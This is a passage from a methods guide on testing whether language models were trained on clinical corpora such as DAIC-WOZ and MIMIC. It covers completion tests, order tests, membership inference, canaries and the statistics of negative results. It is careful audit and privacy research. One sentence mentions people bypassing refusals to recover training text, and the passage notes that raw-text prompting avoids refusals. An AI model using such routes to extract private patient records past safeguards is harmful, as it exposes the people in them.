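### Whom to ask

Most of the information about these routes is not public, so the researcher has to ask the people who have it.

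| Whom to ask | Questions |
|---|---|
| The corpus holder | Has any company received the corpus, or permission to train on it? Which derived datasets and models do you know of? When did you first allow or forbid online services? |
| The model's developer | Which datasets did you use at each training stage, and which portions of them? Did you train on users' prompts, and if so, from which products and dates? Which teacher models did you use, and what was the synthetic data made from? |
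| One's own laboratory | Who sent records to which service, when, and with what settings? Did the prompts include labels? Has anyone shared a model or synthetic data made from the corpus? |

A large developer may not reply, and the researcher should then enter "unknown" in the form, with the date of the request.

The lab's own answers should be easier to get, but they depend on records that few groups keep. For each test, someone should save a dated copy of the provider's terms and a screenshot of the account settings, because both can change later. Asking former members can also help, because a student who tried a few prompts on a free ChatGPT account in 2023 may never have mentioned it in a paper.

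## Testing the model, and what a positive result proves

If the last field of the form is still "unknown" after document checks, searches and enquiries, a researcher can test the model itself. These tests look for behaviour that would be surprising if the model had not been trained on the corpus. How surprising the behaviour is depends on the test's false positive rate, which is how often it reports inclusion when the data was not included. For several common tests, nobody knows this rate.

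| Test | Procedure | Access needed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim completion | Give the start of a record and compare the continuation with the rest | Prompts and replies | Very low for long, unpredictable text |
| Order test | Compare the published order of the records with shuffled orders | Token probabilities | Known, if the published order is arbitrary |
| Membership inference | Check whether the model predicts a record unusually well | Token probabilities | Unknown |
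| Quiz | Ask the model to pick the original from reworded versions | Prompts and replies | Unknown |
| In-context test | Check whether other records from the corpus help the model predict this one | Token probabilities, or thousands of short replies | Unknown |

Token probabilities are the chances that a model gives to each possible next token. Anyone who runs a model with public weights, such as gpt-oss-120b, can read them. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) reports that major commercial providers increasingly restrict these probabilities or switch them off.

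### Asking a model to finish a record

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, ran a verbatim completion test on hospital text. EarlyDx is a benchmark made from 154,834 emergency admissions in MIMIC-IV. A model has to name the patient's diagnoses from what the hospital had on record at admission. Because text from MIMIC circulates widely, the team checked whether three of the models could reproduce some of it:

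1. They cut the findings section of a radiology report in half.
2. They gave the model the first half and asked it to continue.
3. They measured the longest run of tokens that the continuation shared with the real second half.
4. They compared the same continuation with a random report from the same corpus.

The last step is to use the random report as a control. Radiologists reuse stock phrases, so a continuation can match the real report by chance, and the control should show how often that happens.

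| Model | Average longest run: real report | Average longest run: random report | Ten-token match: real report | Ten-token match: random report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3.2% | 0% |
| Nemotron-550B | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0% | 0% |

The longest match was twelve tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that this evidence is too weak to establish memorisation, because a twelve-token match could come from a standard reporting template and the samples for the two proprietary models, GPT-5.5 and Claude, were small. They also conclude that nobody can rule out earlier exposure for those two models. Both conclusions seem right, but the evidence for exposure is even weaker than it looks from the percentages.

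One reason is the sample size, which is unclear in the paper. The results table refers to 200 reports, but the proprietary samples are described in the text as small, and no whole number of reports out of 200 gives 6.3% or 3.2%. If both models had samples of the same size, the smallest that fits is 63 reports, with four matches for GPT-5.5 and two for Claude. If a ten-token match were equally likely with the real report and the random one, the chance that every match would be with the real report is one in four for two matches and one in sixteen for four. For 13 matches, which is close to 6.3% of 200, it is about one in 8,000.

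The text also describes the percentages as a share of ten-token runs, not of reports, but this fits the other figures badly. If the missing half of a report has 60 tokens, it contains 51 such runs, and 6.3% of them is about three per report. A twelve-token match contains three ten-token runs, so nearly every report would need a match that long, but the average longest match was only 3.2 tokens.

The control is also too easy to beat. The first half of a report reveals what kind of scan it describes, and a model that knows radiology will continue a chest X-ray report with something like this invented example:

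> No focal consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax. The cardiomediastinal silhouette is normal.

Those twelve words are routine phrasing that could easily match the second half of another chest X-ray report, but not a random report about a head scan. This may be why even Nemotron's continuations were closer to the real reports than to the random ones. A fairer control would use reports on the same kind of scan with similar opening lines, ideally ones the same hospital wrote after the model's release.

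Li and colleagues argue that contamination doesn't explain how the models ranked on the benchmark, because Nemotron, which showed no signal, was not the weakest model and beat Claude on 1,000 admissions that experts had rechecked. However, the only model below Nemotron was OpenBioLLM-8B, a small medical model that is missing from the completion results. The three tested models rank in the same order on the benchmark's main accuracy measure (0.40 for GPT-5.5, 0.28 for Claude and 0.25 for Nemotron) as they do on ten-token matches, but that isn't evidence of contamination, since three models would fall into a given order by chance one time in six.

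The second reason is better. The models did much worse on diagnoses that the record does not state, where a memorised answer would have helped most. The general-purpose models found only 9% to 31% of these. This is evidence against memorised labels but not against memorised reports, because the diagnoses are in a separate table, and a model could have been trained on the reports without it.

How much a longer match would prove depends on how many other continuations were plausible. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) give a rough upper limit:

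false positive rate ≈ prompts tried / plausible continuations

If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that is no evidence that it trained on a particular document, because no other continuation is nearly as likely. Suppose an interview has about four plausible next tokens at each step. Twelve tokens then have about 17 million possible continuations, so a match is hard to attribute to luck. A templated report might average only 1.3 choices per token, which makes about 23 continuations. Someone who tried 200 such reports should expect eight or nine twelve-token matches from a model that had never trained on any of them. The usual advice is to ask for about 50 tokens, which allows about half a million continuations even in the templated report.

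### Completing text that was not in the training data

A long match still doesn't prove that the exact text was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. When given the first half of a 50-token passage, their 1.6-billion-parameter model produced the second half exactly for about 150,000 passages. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of the passages their models had completed and trained new models on the remaining data. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

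For each passage the researchers looked up that the model could still complete, the original data contained near-copies that the deletion had missed. Other passages were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. When the researchers deleted everything that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1% of the passages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a different model and found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate. A model could similarly complete routine radiology phrases without having trained on the reports they were taken from.

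Liu and colleagues also got models to complete texts that the models had seen only in damaged form. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, and trained existing models on only those copies. When random tokens replaced about half the original ones, even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce one of the texts word for word. A real leak would not consist of 2,000 damaged copies, but the researchers point out that excerpts and faulty transcriptions damage text in similar ways. A model trained on several speech recognisers' transcripts of the same depression interview might reproduce wording from a transcript it had never trained on.

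A long, unpredictable match is strong evidence of contamination, but it may reflect derivative inclusion rather than exact inclusion. If the model completes the participant's words but not the PHQ-8 score, the match doesn't show that the labels were in the training data.

For E-DAIC, the tester should use the original transcripts, not the new ones that Ishikawa and Duke made, because a leaked copy would have the original wording. Testing a commercial model this way sends half of each record to the provider.

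### Whether the model recognises the order of the records

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests the order of the records, which avoids the question of how predictable the text is. Suppose a holder releases a set of interviews in one file, in arbitrary order. A model that never trained on the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other, but a model that did may have learned that the interview about the kitchen comes straight after one about a lost job.

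The tester joins the records in their published order and adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives the log probability of the whole file. The tester then shuffles the records, calculates the log probability again, and repeats this many times. The result is a p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (number of shuffles + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the published order is one of 100 orderings. If no shuffle scores as high, p is 1/100, or 0.01. If four do, p is 5/100, or 0.05. If 49 do, p is 0.5, and the published order scores about the same as a typical shuffle.

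If the file had no influence on the model, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. A tester who reports contamination only when p is 0.01 or less will therefore have a false positive rate of at most 1%, and can establish this without training another model.

The p-value can't fall below 0.01 with 99 shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also developed a version that divides the file into blocks. It compares the published order's score with the average score of the shuffled orders in each block, then tests whether the published order scores better across the blocks. This version can give much smaller p-values. It also suits long records such as the DAIC-WOZ transcripts, which together come to about 150,000 words.

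A clinical corpus satisfies the test's assumptions only if its published order is arbitrary, and many corpora fail this condition. If the records contain dates or rising identification numbers, any competent model will assign a higher probability to them in sequence. If several notes about one patient are adjacent, each makes the next easier to predict. A change of procedure halfway through the project can have the same effect.

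Hospital notes could still qualify if the holder assigned patient numbers at random and sorted the file by them. The tester would remove the numbers and shuffle the order of the patients, keeping each patient's notes together and in their original sequence.

The order test has a different problem with DAIC-WOZ, because each session's transcript is a separate file and a crawler may not collect the files in any fixed order. *Excess Separability* points out that the test cannot detect data that arrived one item at a time or in a different file layout.

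The PHQ-8 scores may be a better target if they are in one table. The rows probably follow the participant numbers, so their order is not arbitrary, but a tester could shuffle only the scores. This would work if the scores were unrelated to the numbering, but not if, for example, the project had recruited people from a clinic first and volunteers from the general public later. A low p-value would be serious, because it would mean that the labels were in the training data.

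A tester can check the assumption that the published order is arbitrary by running the test on a model that cannot have trained on the corpus. If that model also assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones, the order is not arbitrary. Oren and colleagues checked eight public benchmarks this way with BioMedLM, which trained only on biomedical papers and abstracts from PubMed.

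Running many tests also makes a false positive more likely. In the team's 38 comparisons of models and benchmarks, the lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a science benchmark. Among 38 independent tests, at least one would produce a p-value that low by chance about 4% of the time, and the researchers advise caution about this result.

### Membership inference and its missing comparison

Membership inference usually starts from the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts a text well:

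loss = average over all tokens of −log₂(probability of the token)

The last four words of the invented interview line are "until it gets light". If the model assigns them probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, their values are 3, 1, 2 and 1, and the loss is the average, 1.75. A simple test classifies a text as part of the training data if its loss is below a chosen threshold, such as 2.

A phrase from an interview could have a low loss because the interview was in the training data, or because the phrase is ordinary English. To tell which, a tester would need to know the interview's loss on models trained on all the same data except the interview. Outsiders can't train such models, which is why Zhang and colleagues reject membership inference as proof.

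As a substitute, many researchers measure how often the test wrongly flags texts that cannot have been in the training data, such as interviews recorded after the model's release. These texts may differ from the older ones in more than date, as with the older and newer O'Reilly books. For instance, the interviewer's questions may have changed.

Even with a perfectly matched set of new interviews, a tester could misjudge the false positive rate for a particular interview. Suppose that half of all models trained without that interview happen to give it a low loss, but every such model gives all the comparison interviews a high loss. The tester sees no false alarms in the comparison set and concludes that the false positive rate is zero, when the rate for that interview is 50%.

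Tests can also mistake similar records for training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022) studied image models in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* and found that tests often flagged images that only resembled a training image. The false positive rate on these images was up to several thousand times higher than on the whole dataset. That figure may not apply to language models, but many hospital reports closely resemble one another. Two normal chest X-ray reports can differ by only a few words, so a positive result for one may occur because the other was in the training data.

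For the three kinds of evidence that Zhang and colleagues do accept, a tester can estimate the false positive rate without training a new model:

- **A random canary.** Before release, the holder picks one string at random from a large set and adds it to the data. The tester later ranks the whole set by the model's loss. If the model knows nothing about the choice, the chance that the real string is among the k lowest of N strings is at most k/N.
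- **A watermark.** A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the holder words the text so that it contains more green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text will also produce too many. In one example, a passage that should have about 9 green tokens has 28, which would happen by luck about 7 times in 100 trillion.
- **Verbatim extraction.** The tester gets the model to produce a long, unpredictable piece of the data. Its false positive rate is the estimate given earlier, prompts divided by plausible continuations.

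Watermarking is a poor fit for clinical interviews because rewording what a participant said damages the data. The signal might also be too weak to detect. Zhang and colleagues cite detection with as little as 5% of the training text watermarked, but a few hundred interviews would make up far less than 1% of a pretraining corpus.

### Quizzes and in-context tests

A quiz works even when the model returns only text. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2025) used much the same format as the test on the O'Reilly books, but GPT-4 reworded each record only by replacing some words with synonyms, and the quiz added the option "none of these".

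Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, whatever the options contain. Golchin and Surdeanu therefore first give a quiz without the original, and then put the original where the model rarely chooses. They correct the result for the choices the model would have made anyway:

corrected score = (share with the original − share without it) / (1 − share without it)

If the model picks option B in 60% of questions where B is the original and in 10% where it is not, the corrected score is 0.5/0.9, or about 56%.

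The correction accounts for an option's position but not its style. A reworded version of the invented line might begin "i haven't truly been slumbering since my sibling relocated". A model that has never encountered the interview could still pick the original because it sounds like a person talking. Poor rewording can also distort comparisons. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used a similar quiz on GPT-4 and PaLM 2 and got contamination estimates that varied widely between languages within the same dataset. One suggested reason was that the models reworded text badly in some languages.

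*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that measures how well a model predicts a record, first alone and then with another record from the same corpus placed before it. The added record usually helps if the corpus is new to the model. If the model has already learned the corpus, the added record helps little and may interfere with what the model memorised. The score is the percentage of records that the model predicts worse with the added record.

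Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning, but say that a high score doesn't prove the dataset was in the training data. When they trained a model on some MMLU questions, it also scored high on MMLU questions it hadn't trained on. MedGemma might show the same pattern on the MIMIC-CXR reports that Google held out, because it has learned the hospital's reporting style.

Lau and colleagues adapted the idea for services that give no probabilities by checking whether the example changes the model's next token. Testing 100 documents takes up to 3,200 requests. They found the method unreliable for two Claude models, which mostly answered as a chat assistant instead of continuing the text. For Kimi and DeepSeek models, datasets they expected to be in the training data did not clearly stand out from new ones. The method also requires the tester to write the start of the model's reply,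 which some providers no longer allow. Lau and colleagues conclude that this kind of evidence alone cannot prove that a developer trained on particular data.

### What a corpus holder can plant before release

A holder can avoid many of these problems by making and recording a random choice before releasing the corpus. The tester then knows what results to expect if the model has learned nothing from the release.

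The simplest measure is a canary, such as a random nine-digit number that the holder could write at the top of each transcript, in a field that researchers ignore during analysis. To test a later model, the holder compares its loss on one of these numbers with its loss on 999 other random numbers in the same place. If the model wasn't trained on the real number, that number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. If the service doesn't provide probabilities, the holder can give the model the text before the number and ask for the next nine digits. A single random guess has a one in a billion chance of being correct.

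The canary number must not appear in anything else the model might train on, so the holder should not print it in a paper or manual. Each file needs its own canary, because a canary in the corpus's README shows only that the README was in the training data. Different numbers in different users' copies could also reveal whose copy leaked. But canaries are easy to lose. Someone who pastes an interview into a forum may leave out the header containing the canary, and a developer's filter for personal information may remove long numbers.

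Randomizing record order doesn't require adding text to the corpus. The holder shuffles the records with a random number generator, puts them in one file and tells researchers that the order is random. The order test then has exactly the false positive rate the tester chooses. Oren and colleagues recommend this to everyone who publishes a dataset. If a corpus has several records per patient, the holder should shuffle the patients. Participant numbers should also be random, so that sorting by number doesn't restore the order in which people joined.

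The third measure is to withhold part of the corpus. The holder divides the participants at random, releases one group's data and keeps the other's private. *Excess Separability* describes a random division as the only way to get two exactly comparable sets. It refers to researchers who train the model themselves, but a holder who controls the release can also divide the data at random.

Suppose the holder releases three interviews and withholds three, and a later model has a lower loss on each released interview than on any withheld one. There are 20 ways to choose three interviews out of six, and only one picks the three with the lowest loss. If the release had no influence on the model, this result would occur by luck one time in 20, so the false positive rate is 5%. With more interviews, the holder can compare the real division with thousands of random ones. The holder can use almost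 any score, including the simple loss, as long as they choose it before looking at the results.

A difference between the groups doesn't show that the released files were in the training data, because the model may have learned from papers that quoted the released interviews. Zhang and colleagues reject a related method, which compares a published text with its unpublished drafts, partly for this reason. A model that had never trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to an alternative the author had rejected, because so many other pages mention it. This sensitivity is useful to someone who also wants to detect derivative inclusion.

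Withholding data leaves researchers with fewer interviews to study. The withheld interviews must also stay private, so nobody can quote them in a paper or send them to an online service that might keep them. All three measures have to come before the release. The holders of DAIC-WOZ and MIMIC-III can add canaries to new versions, but not to the copies that researchers downloaded years ago.

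## What a negative result proves

DAIC-WOZ and MIMIC-III were released without canaries, so researchers usually test whether a model was trained on them by asking it to complete a record. The test may well find nothing, as when Nemotron-550B did not reproduce ten consecutive tokens of any radiology report in the EarlyDx test. Researchers tend to report such a result as "we found no memorisation", and readers tend to conclude that the corpus was not in the training data. How strongly the result supports that conclusion depends on how often the test would have found something if the corpus had been there.

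### The chance of missing an included corpus

Let r be the chance that a model reproduces a record when prompted, given that the record was in its training data. The chance that it fails on one record is 1 − r. If a tester tries n records and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the model fails on all of them is:

chance of a miss = (1 − r)^n

| r | 50 records | 200 records | 1,000 records |
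|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 61% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

If r is 5%, a test of 200 records will almost never miss an included corpus. If r is 1%, the test will miss it about 13% of the time, and if r is 0.1%, about 82% of the time, even though every record was in the training data.

The same formula gives an upper bound on r. If r were 1.5%, a tester would get zero hits in 200 only about 5% of the time, so zero hits gives a 95% upper bound on r of about 1.5%. That bound applies only if the corpus was included. It doesn't limit the probability that the corpus was included, because a corpus that was left out and one that was included with an r of 0.1% will both usually give zero hits.

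A small corpus also limits the test. When r is 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 records for a 95% chance of at least one hit, but DAIC-WOZ has only 189 interviews. Prompting ten times with each interview does not increase the number of records. Shihab and colleagues count all the outputs from one item as a single outcome, and near-duplicate items as one item, because counting them separately would make the test look more powerful than it is.

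If only part of the corpus leaked, the effective n is smaller still. Suppose 12 of the 189 transcripts were in the training data and r is 5%. The tester tries all 189, but only those 12 can produce a hit, so the chance of getting no hits is 0.95^12, or about 54%.

The formula also assumes that the prompts do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose the leaked files have a timestamp before every line and the tester's prompts have none. If there is a 50% chance that this difference blocks recall completely, the test will miss the corpus at least half the time, no matter how many records the tester tries.

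### How often models reproduce their training text

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. Most of this was web text, but they mixed in long passages from public-domain books. They chose several repetition counts between 1 and 128 and used 500 different passages for each count. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and compared its continuation with the book.

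No model reproduced the next 50 tokens of a passage that had occurred fewer than eight times. At eight copies, only the largest model did, for 2 of the 500 passages. At 128 copies, the same model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens of 248 passages.

For text that occurs once, zero hits in 500 means that r is probably below 0.6%. Even at 0.6%, a test with 200 records would miss an included corpus 30% of the time, and r could be far lower. For text that occurs eight times, r for the largest model was 0.4%, and the same test would miss the corpus about 45% of the time.

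These models are small by current standards, and the rate may differ for a much larger model trained on much more text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts a random number of times, from 0 to 256, into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. The larger model memorised text after fewer copies, but a given number of copies had less effect when the training data contained 500 billion tokens than when it contained 100 billion. Commercial models are larger than these and train on trillions of tokens, which have opposite effects on memorisation, so these results don't directly give the rate for a model like gpt-oss-120b.

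How well a model memorizes a text also depends on when the text appears in training. Wei and colleagues found that text seen only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memory by the end, while text seen only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread over the whole run. This pattern may not hold for all models. *Apertus*, discussed below, reports hints of the opposite, with slightly stronger memory of passages from the earlier part of training.

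Exact reproduction is also one of the less sensitive signs of memory, because a model can learn something from a record that it cannot reproduce word for word. For one set of Wikipedia passages in *Hubble*, the model's loss was measurably lower after 4 copies, but the model began to reproduce passages exactly only at 16. On three of the benchmarks that Wei and colleagues inserted, a single copy raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on those questions.

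In a more extreme case, *Apertus* (2025) reports no verbatim memorisation of book passages that were repeated up to 128 times in the pretraining data of two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. This held for every number of copies and every prompt length. The developers had trained the models with a method that skips some tokens when calculating the loss, so a model never learns to predict those tokens from a given passage, and its output diverges from the passage when it reaches them. For a model trained this way, a completion test gives a negative result whether or not the corpus was in the training data.

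### The prompt changes the rate

A poorly chosen prompt can lower r a great deal. Xu and colleagues found that recall was best when the prompt began exactly where the training sequence began, and fell sharply when the prompt began even slightly later. Longer prompts recovered only part of the loss. They also found that text was harder to extract if it sat deeper in the training sequence. Developers usually join several documents into one sequence, so many documents end up deep in it, and an outsider cannot know where a leaked transcript fell.

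It therefore makes sense to start a prompt with the first words of the file. But Ellie opens the interviews in much the same way. If the first 50 tokens contain only her introduction, they match nearly every interview in the corpus, so even for a model that had memorised them all, the prompt doesn't identify which one to continue. The prompt has to continue until the participant has said something distinctive.

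*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) tested a model that works with medical codes rather than text and is known to have trained on MIMIC-IV. The researchers removed every mention of a sensitive condition from a patient's record and checked how often the model still predicted it. By their criterion, the model predicted a withheld mental health diagnosis for no patients when given only facts such as age and sex, but for 202 patients when given the first 50 codes of the record. The researchers point out that many of those predictions may be sound medical inference rather than memory. Still, a tester who had tried only the short prompts would have reported that the model revealed none of these diagnoses.

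### Medical models that trained on hospital notes

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found much higher rates in Me-LLaMA, a version of LLaMA 2 with continued training on 129 billion tokens of mostly medical text, including MIMIC-III notes. Li and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter version the first 50 tokens of a note and let it write 500 more. For 15.3% of the notes, the continuation contained at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original. The figure was 0.1% for the smallest LLaMA 2 model without the added medical training.

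If r were always 15%, a negative result would be very informative, since a test with only 20 records would miss an included corpus about 4% of the time. But there are several reasons not to expect this rate for an interview that a web crawler happened to collect.

Me-LLaMA was trained on the notes at the end of its training, when memorization tends to be stronger. Each note was also less diluted in its 129 billion tokens of extra training text than it would be in the 22 trillion tokens used to pretrain the larger K2-Horizon models, which is about 170 times as much. The notes made up about 1% of Me-LLaMA's extra training text, while all the DAIC-WOZ transcripts together would make up roughly one token in 110 million of the K2-Horizon pretraining data.

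As in the EarlyDx test, stock phrases probably explain some of the matches. The comparison with LLaMA 2 can't distinguish these phrases from text memorized from a particular patient's note, because LLaMA 2 had not learned the hospital's style at all. In the team's tests on clinical guidelines, where rates were also high, 192 of the 400 long matches they read were copies of the same website disclaimer.

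The results for scientific abstracts support this explanation. Meditron, another medical model built on LLaMA 2, continued its training on about 16 million PubMed abstracts. Its 7-billion-parameter version then reproduced 30 tokens from 0.50% of them, compared with 0.51% for LLaMA 2. Li and colleagues suggest that LLaMA 2 may already have trained on the abstracts. That may partly explain the similar rates, but the original LLaMA reached 0.35% even though its training data did not overlap with Meditron's medical text, so much of the rate seems to come from predictable wording. Continued training on a medical text therefore does not make the model recite it. Depression interviews contain spontaneous speech with few templates, so in this respect they are probably closer to the abstracts than to the hospital notes. At an r of 0.5%, a test with 200 records misses a corpus that was in the training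 data 37% of the time.

### The null results for MedNLI and RadNLI

MedNLI and RadNLI, two datasets derived from MIMIC, have published negative results. Both consist of sentence pairs, and a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. The MedNLI pairs start from sentences in MIMIC-III notes, and RadNLI uses chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR. *Add model-based results for MedNLI, RadNLI for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, j-chim's contribution to a public contamination registry, reports 0% contamination for both models on all three portions of MedNLI and both portions of RadNLI.

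*Time Travel in LLMs* introduced the method. The tester names the dataset and split, gives the model the first sentence and the label, and asks for the exact second sentence from the dataset. The tester then compares the answer with the real sentence using a word-overlap score and, separately, a GPT-4 judge. The overlap score flagged some possible matches, but the judge rejected them, and the reported 0% is based on the judge's verdicts. The judge may well be right, since short clinical sentences can overlap by chance.

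The entry does not state how many sentence pairs each run used. If each of the three runs per portion had used 10 pairs, the test would have covered at most 30 pairs per portion, and zero hits in 30 would put an upper bound of about 10% on r. The entry also reports no positive control, that is, no test on text known to be in the training data, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have reproduced any dataset of this kind under the same instructions.

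The result makes it unlikely that the two models could readily reproduce these datasets from memory, but it is much weaker evidence about MIMIC itself. A doctor wrote the second sentence of each MedNLI pair for the dataset, so that sentence is not in the hospital notes. A model that had memorized the notes would still have failed to reproduce it. The result applies only to the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that j-chim tested.

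### Tests that use probabilities

A tester who can read a model's token probabilities does not have to wait for it to recite anything. Small differences in loss can add up over many records. Shihab and colleagues worked out how many records this takes. Let e be the gap between the average scores of included and unseen records, measured in standard deviations, and let α be the fraction of the corpus that was in the training data. For a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%:

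records needed ≈ 6.2 / (α × e)²

Because of the square, halving the fraction that leaked means that the tester needs four times as many records.

*Hubble* gives an idea of e for text that a model saw once. For the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, loss distinguished book passages seen once from unseen ones with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, e is about 0.14. The tester would then need about 320 records if the whole corpus had been included and about 1,300 if half of it had. For passages seen 64 times, the AUROC was almost 1, so a handful of records would be enough.

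The formula also overestimates power. Shihab and colleagues used it to plan tests with 80% power in nine settings, but the actual power was between 1% and 74%. They got better plans by simulating the exact test on records whose status they knew, but a tester usually has no such records for a closed model.

The same team tested which forms of inclusion can be detected. They trained a small model further on four copies of each benchmark question and measured how far its scores for these questions shifted from its scores for unseen ones. On a standardised scale, the shift was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with reordered words. When the model trained only on the answers, the shift was indistinguishable from zero. The experiment used one 160-million-parameter model, so the sizes of these shifts may not carry over to other models. Still, a negative result on the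 text of an interview should not count as evidence that a list of PHQ-8 scores was absent from the training data.

### Detectors under realistic conditions

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) compared three detectors on 25 models, mostly using data already known to be in or out of the model's training set. The detectors were correct in 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60%. Each detector ran with its default settings, so careful tuning might have improved the results.

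The most successful method was dataset inference. It combines several measures of how well the model predicts each text and compares the suspect dataset with one the model has certainly not trained on. It worked well when the two datasets were similar. On Pythia models, whose training data is public, it was right in 28 of 32 cases with about 2,000 documents per dataset.

Dataset inference gave false positives when the two sets of text it compared differed in more than whether the model had trained on them. OLMo 2 had trained on the training portion of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but not on those of MMLU or DROP. Dataset inference compared each training portion with the test portion of the same benchmark and flagged all three as training data, at all three model sizes. The false positives for MMLU and DROP probably arose because their training and test portions differ in difficulty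 or style. *WildTrace* (2026) reports a related problem in detectors for post-training data, which appear more accurate than they are when the unseen comparison texts come from a different domain.

The medical results matter more for interpreting a negative finding. Zarzecki and colleagues tested seven medical models, including two versions of MedGemma, on two sets of exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. All seven had trained on the training portions of both sets. Dataset inference detected the MedMCQA training portion in four models and the MedQA training portion in none, so it found 4 of 14 inclusions, a power of 29%. It correctly cleared every unseen test portion, but a method that always answered "not included" would have done the same.

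The second method, post-hoc dataset inference, needs no unseen data because a language model, the generator, writes the comparison texts. When the generator had only 2,000 documents to learn from, a simple classifier could tell its text from the real documents without consulting the audited model, and the method was right in 12 of 32 cases. When the generator had learned from nearly the full datasets, the method was right in 23. DAIC-WOZ has far fewer than 2,000 documents.

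The in-context test of Zawalski and colleagues had a different weakness. It could separate broad kinds of source, such as pretraining text and benchmarks, but it could not separate training texts from held-out texts in the same dataset. For four parts of the Pythia models' training corpus, it flagged both.

Zarzecki and colleagues also inferred from a negative result that Google probably had not trained Gemma 3 on the GSM8K training problems. Among three families of industry models, Gemma 3 was the only one that dataset inference did not flag on those problems, and its in-context scores were lower too. The contrast with the other families is some evidence, but nobody outside Google can check the conclusion, and dataset inference had missed most of the known inclusions in the medical models.

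### Traces that later training can hide

Most of the controlled experiments on r used models straight after pretraining. Users mostly interact with models that have also gone through post-training, which can weaken the signs of contamination without removing its benefit.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained a model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers. A loss-based test could then distinguish these questions from the other half with an average AUROC of 75%, which fell to 61% after a short period of reinforcement learning on unrelated questions. The model had become more confident about questions in general, so the ones it had trained on stood out less.

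The contaminated model's score stayed high, at 45.6% of the benchmark questions correct, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through the same stages without those questions. (Wang and colleagues report a larger inflation of 7.14 points because they compare with the clean model before reinforcement learning.) Ordinary further training on worked examples did not hide the traces in the same way. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that up to 87% of what medical models had memorised survived later fine-tuning.

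Wang and colleagues' result shows that a weak signal in a finished model may have been stronger at an earlier stage. They introduced the contamination during fine-tuning and tested maths and science questions, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would hide an interview the model saw in pretraining. Data that a developer uses only in reinforcement learning is even harder to detect. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors performed close to random guessing on such data, although its own method did better.

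Post-training also teaches models to behave as assistants, so a model given the start of an interview may offer support, summarise the text, or decline to continue it because it looks like private medical information. Some services also block long quotations. None of these responses shows that the model has not memorised the text. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people bypassed such safeguards and recovered training text.

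A refusal should therefore not count as a failed recall. If a tester sends 200 prompts and the model declines 150 of them, n is 50 and the upper bound on r rises from 1.5% to about 6%. With public weights, the tester can often avoid refusals by leaving out the chat format and having the model continue the raw text.

### What a negative report should contain

A reader can judge a negative result only if the report gives the number of independent records, the prompts, and the rule for counting a hit. It should also state how many replies were refusals and give the smallest r that the test had a good chance of detecting. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, that is:

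smallest detectable r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The report also needs a positive control, in which the tester runs the same prompts on text that was in the training data. This text should resemble the corpus in style and length, and should not be much more common in the training data. A software licence would be a poor choice because models easily reproduce such boilerplate, as *Train Once, Answer All* found. If the model's training data is published, the tester can search it for interview transcripts that occur only once or twice.

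As Shihab and colleagues acknowledge, a tester usually cannot be certain that any particular text was in a closed model's training data. The tester can use transcripts that have been on public websites for years and state that their inclusion is only presumed, or train an open model on part of the corpus and test that model instead. The second option overestimates r, because the open model was trained on the transcripts recently and as part of a small dataset, as Me-LLaMA was on its hospital notes.

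An invented report might read:

We gave the model the first 150 tokens of each of the 189 transcripts and asked it to continue the text. It declined 39 times, and none of the other 150 continuations shared 50 consecutive tokens with the original. If each continuation had at least a 2% chance of such a match, the test had at least a 95% chance of finding one. We repeated the test with 150 podcast interviews whose transcripts have been public since 2018 and are presumably in the training data, and again found no matches.

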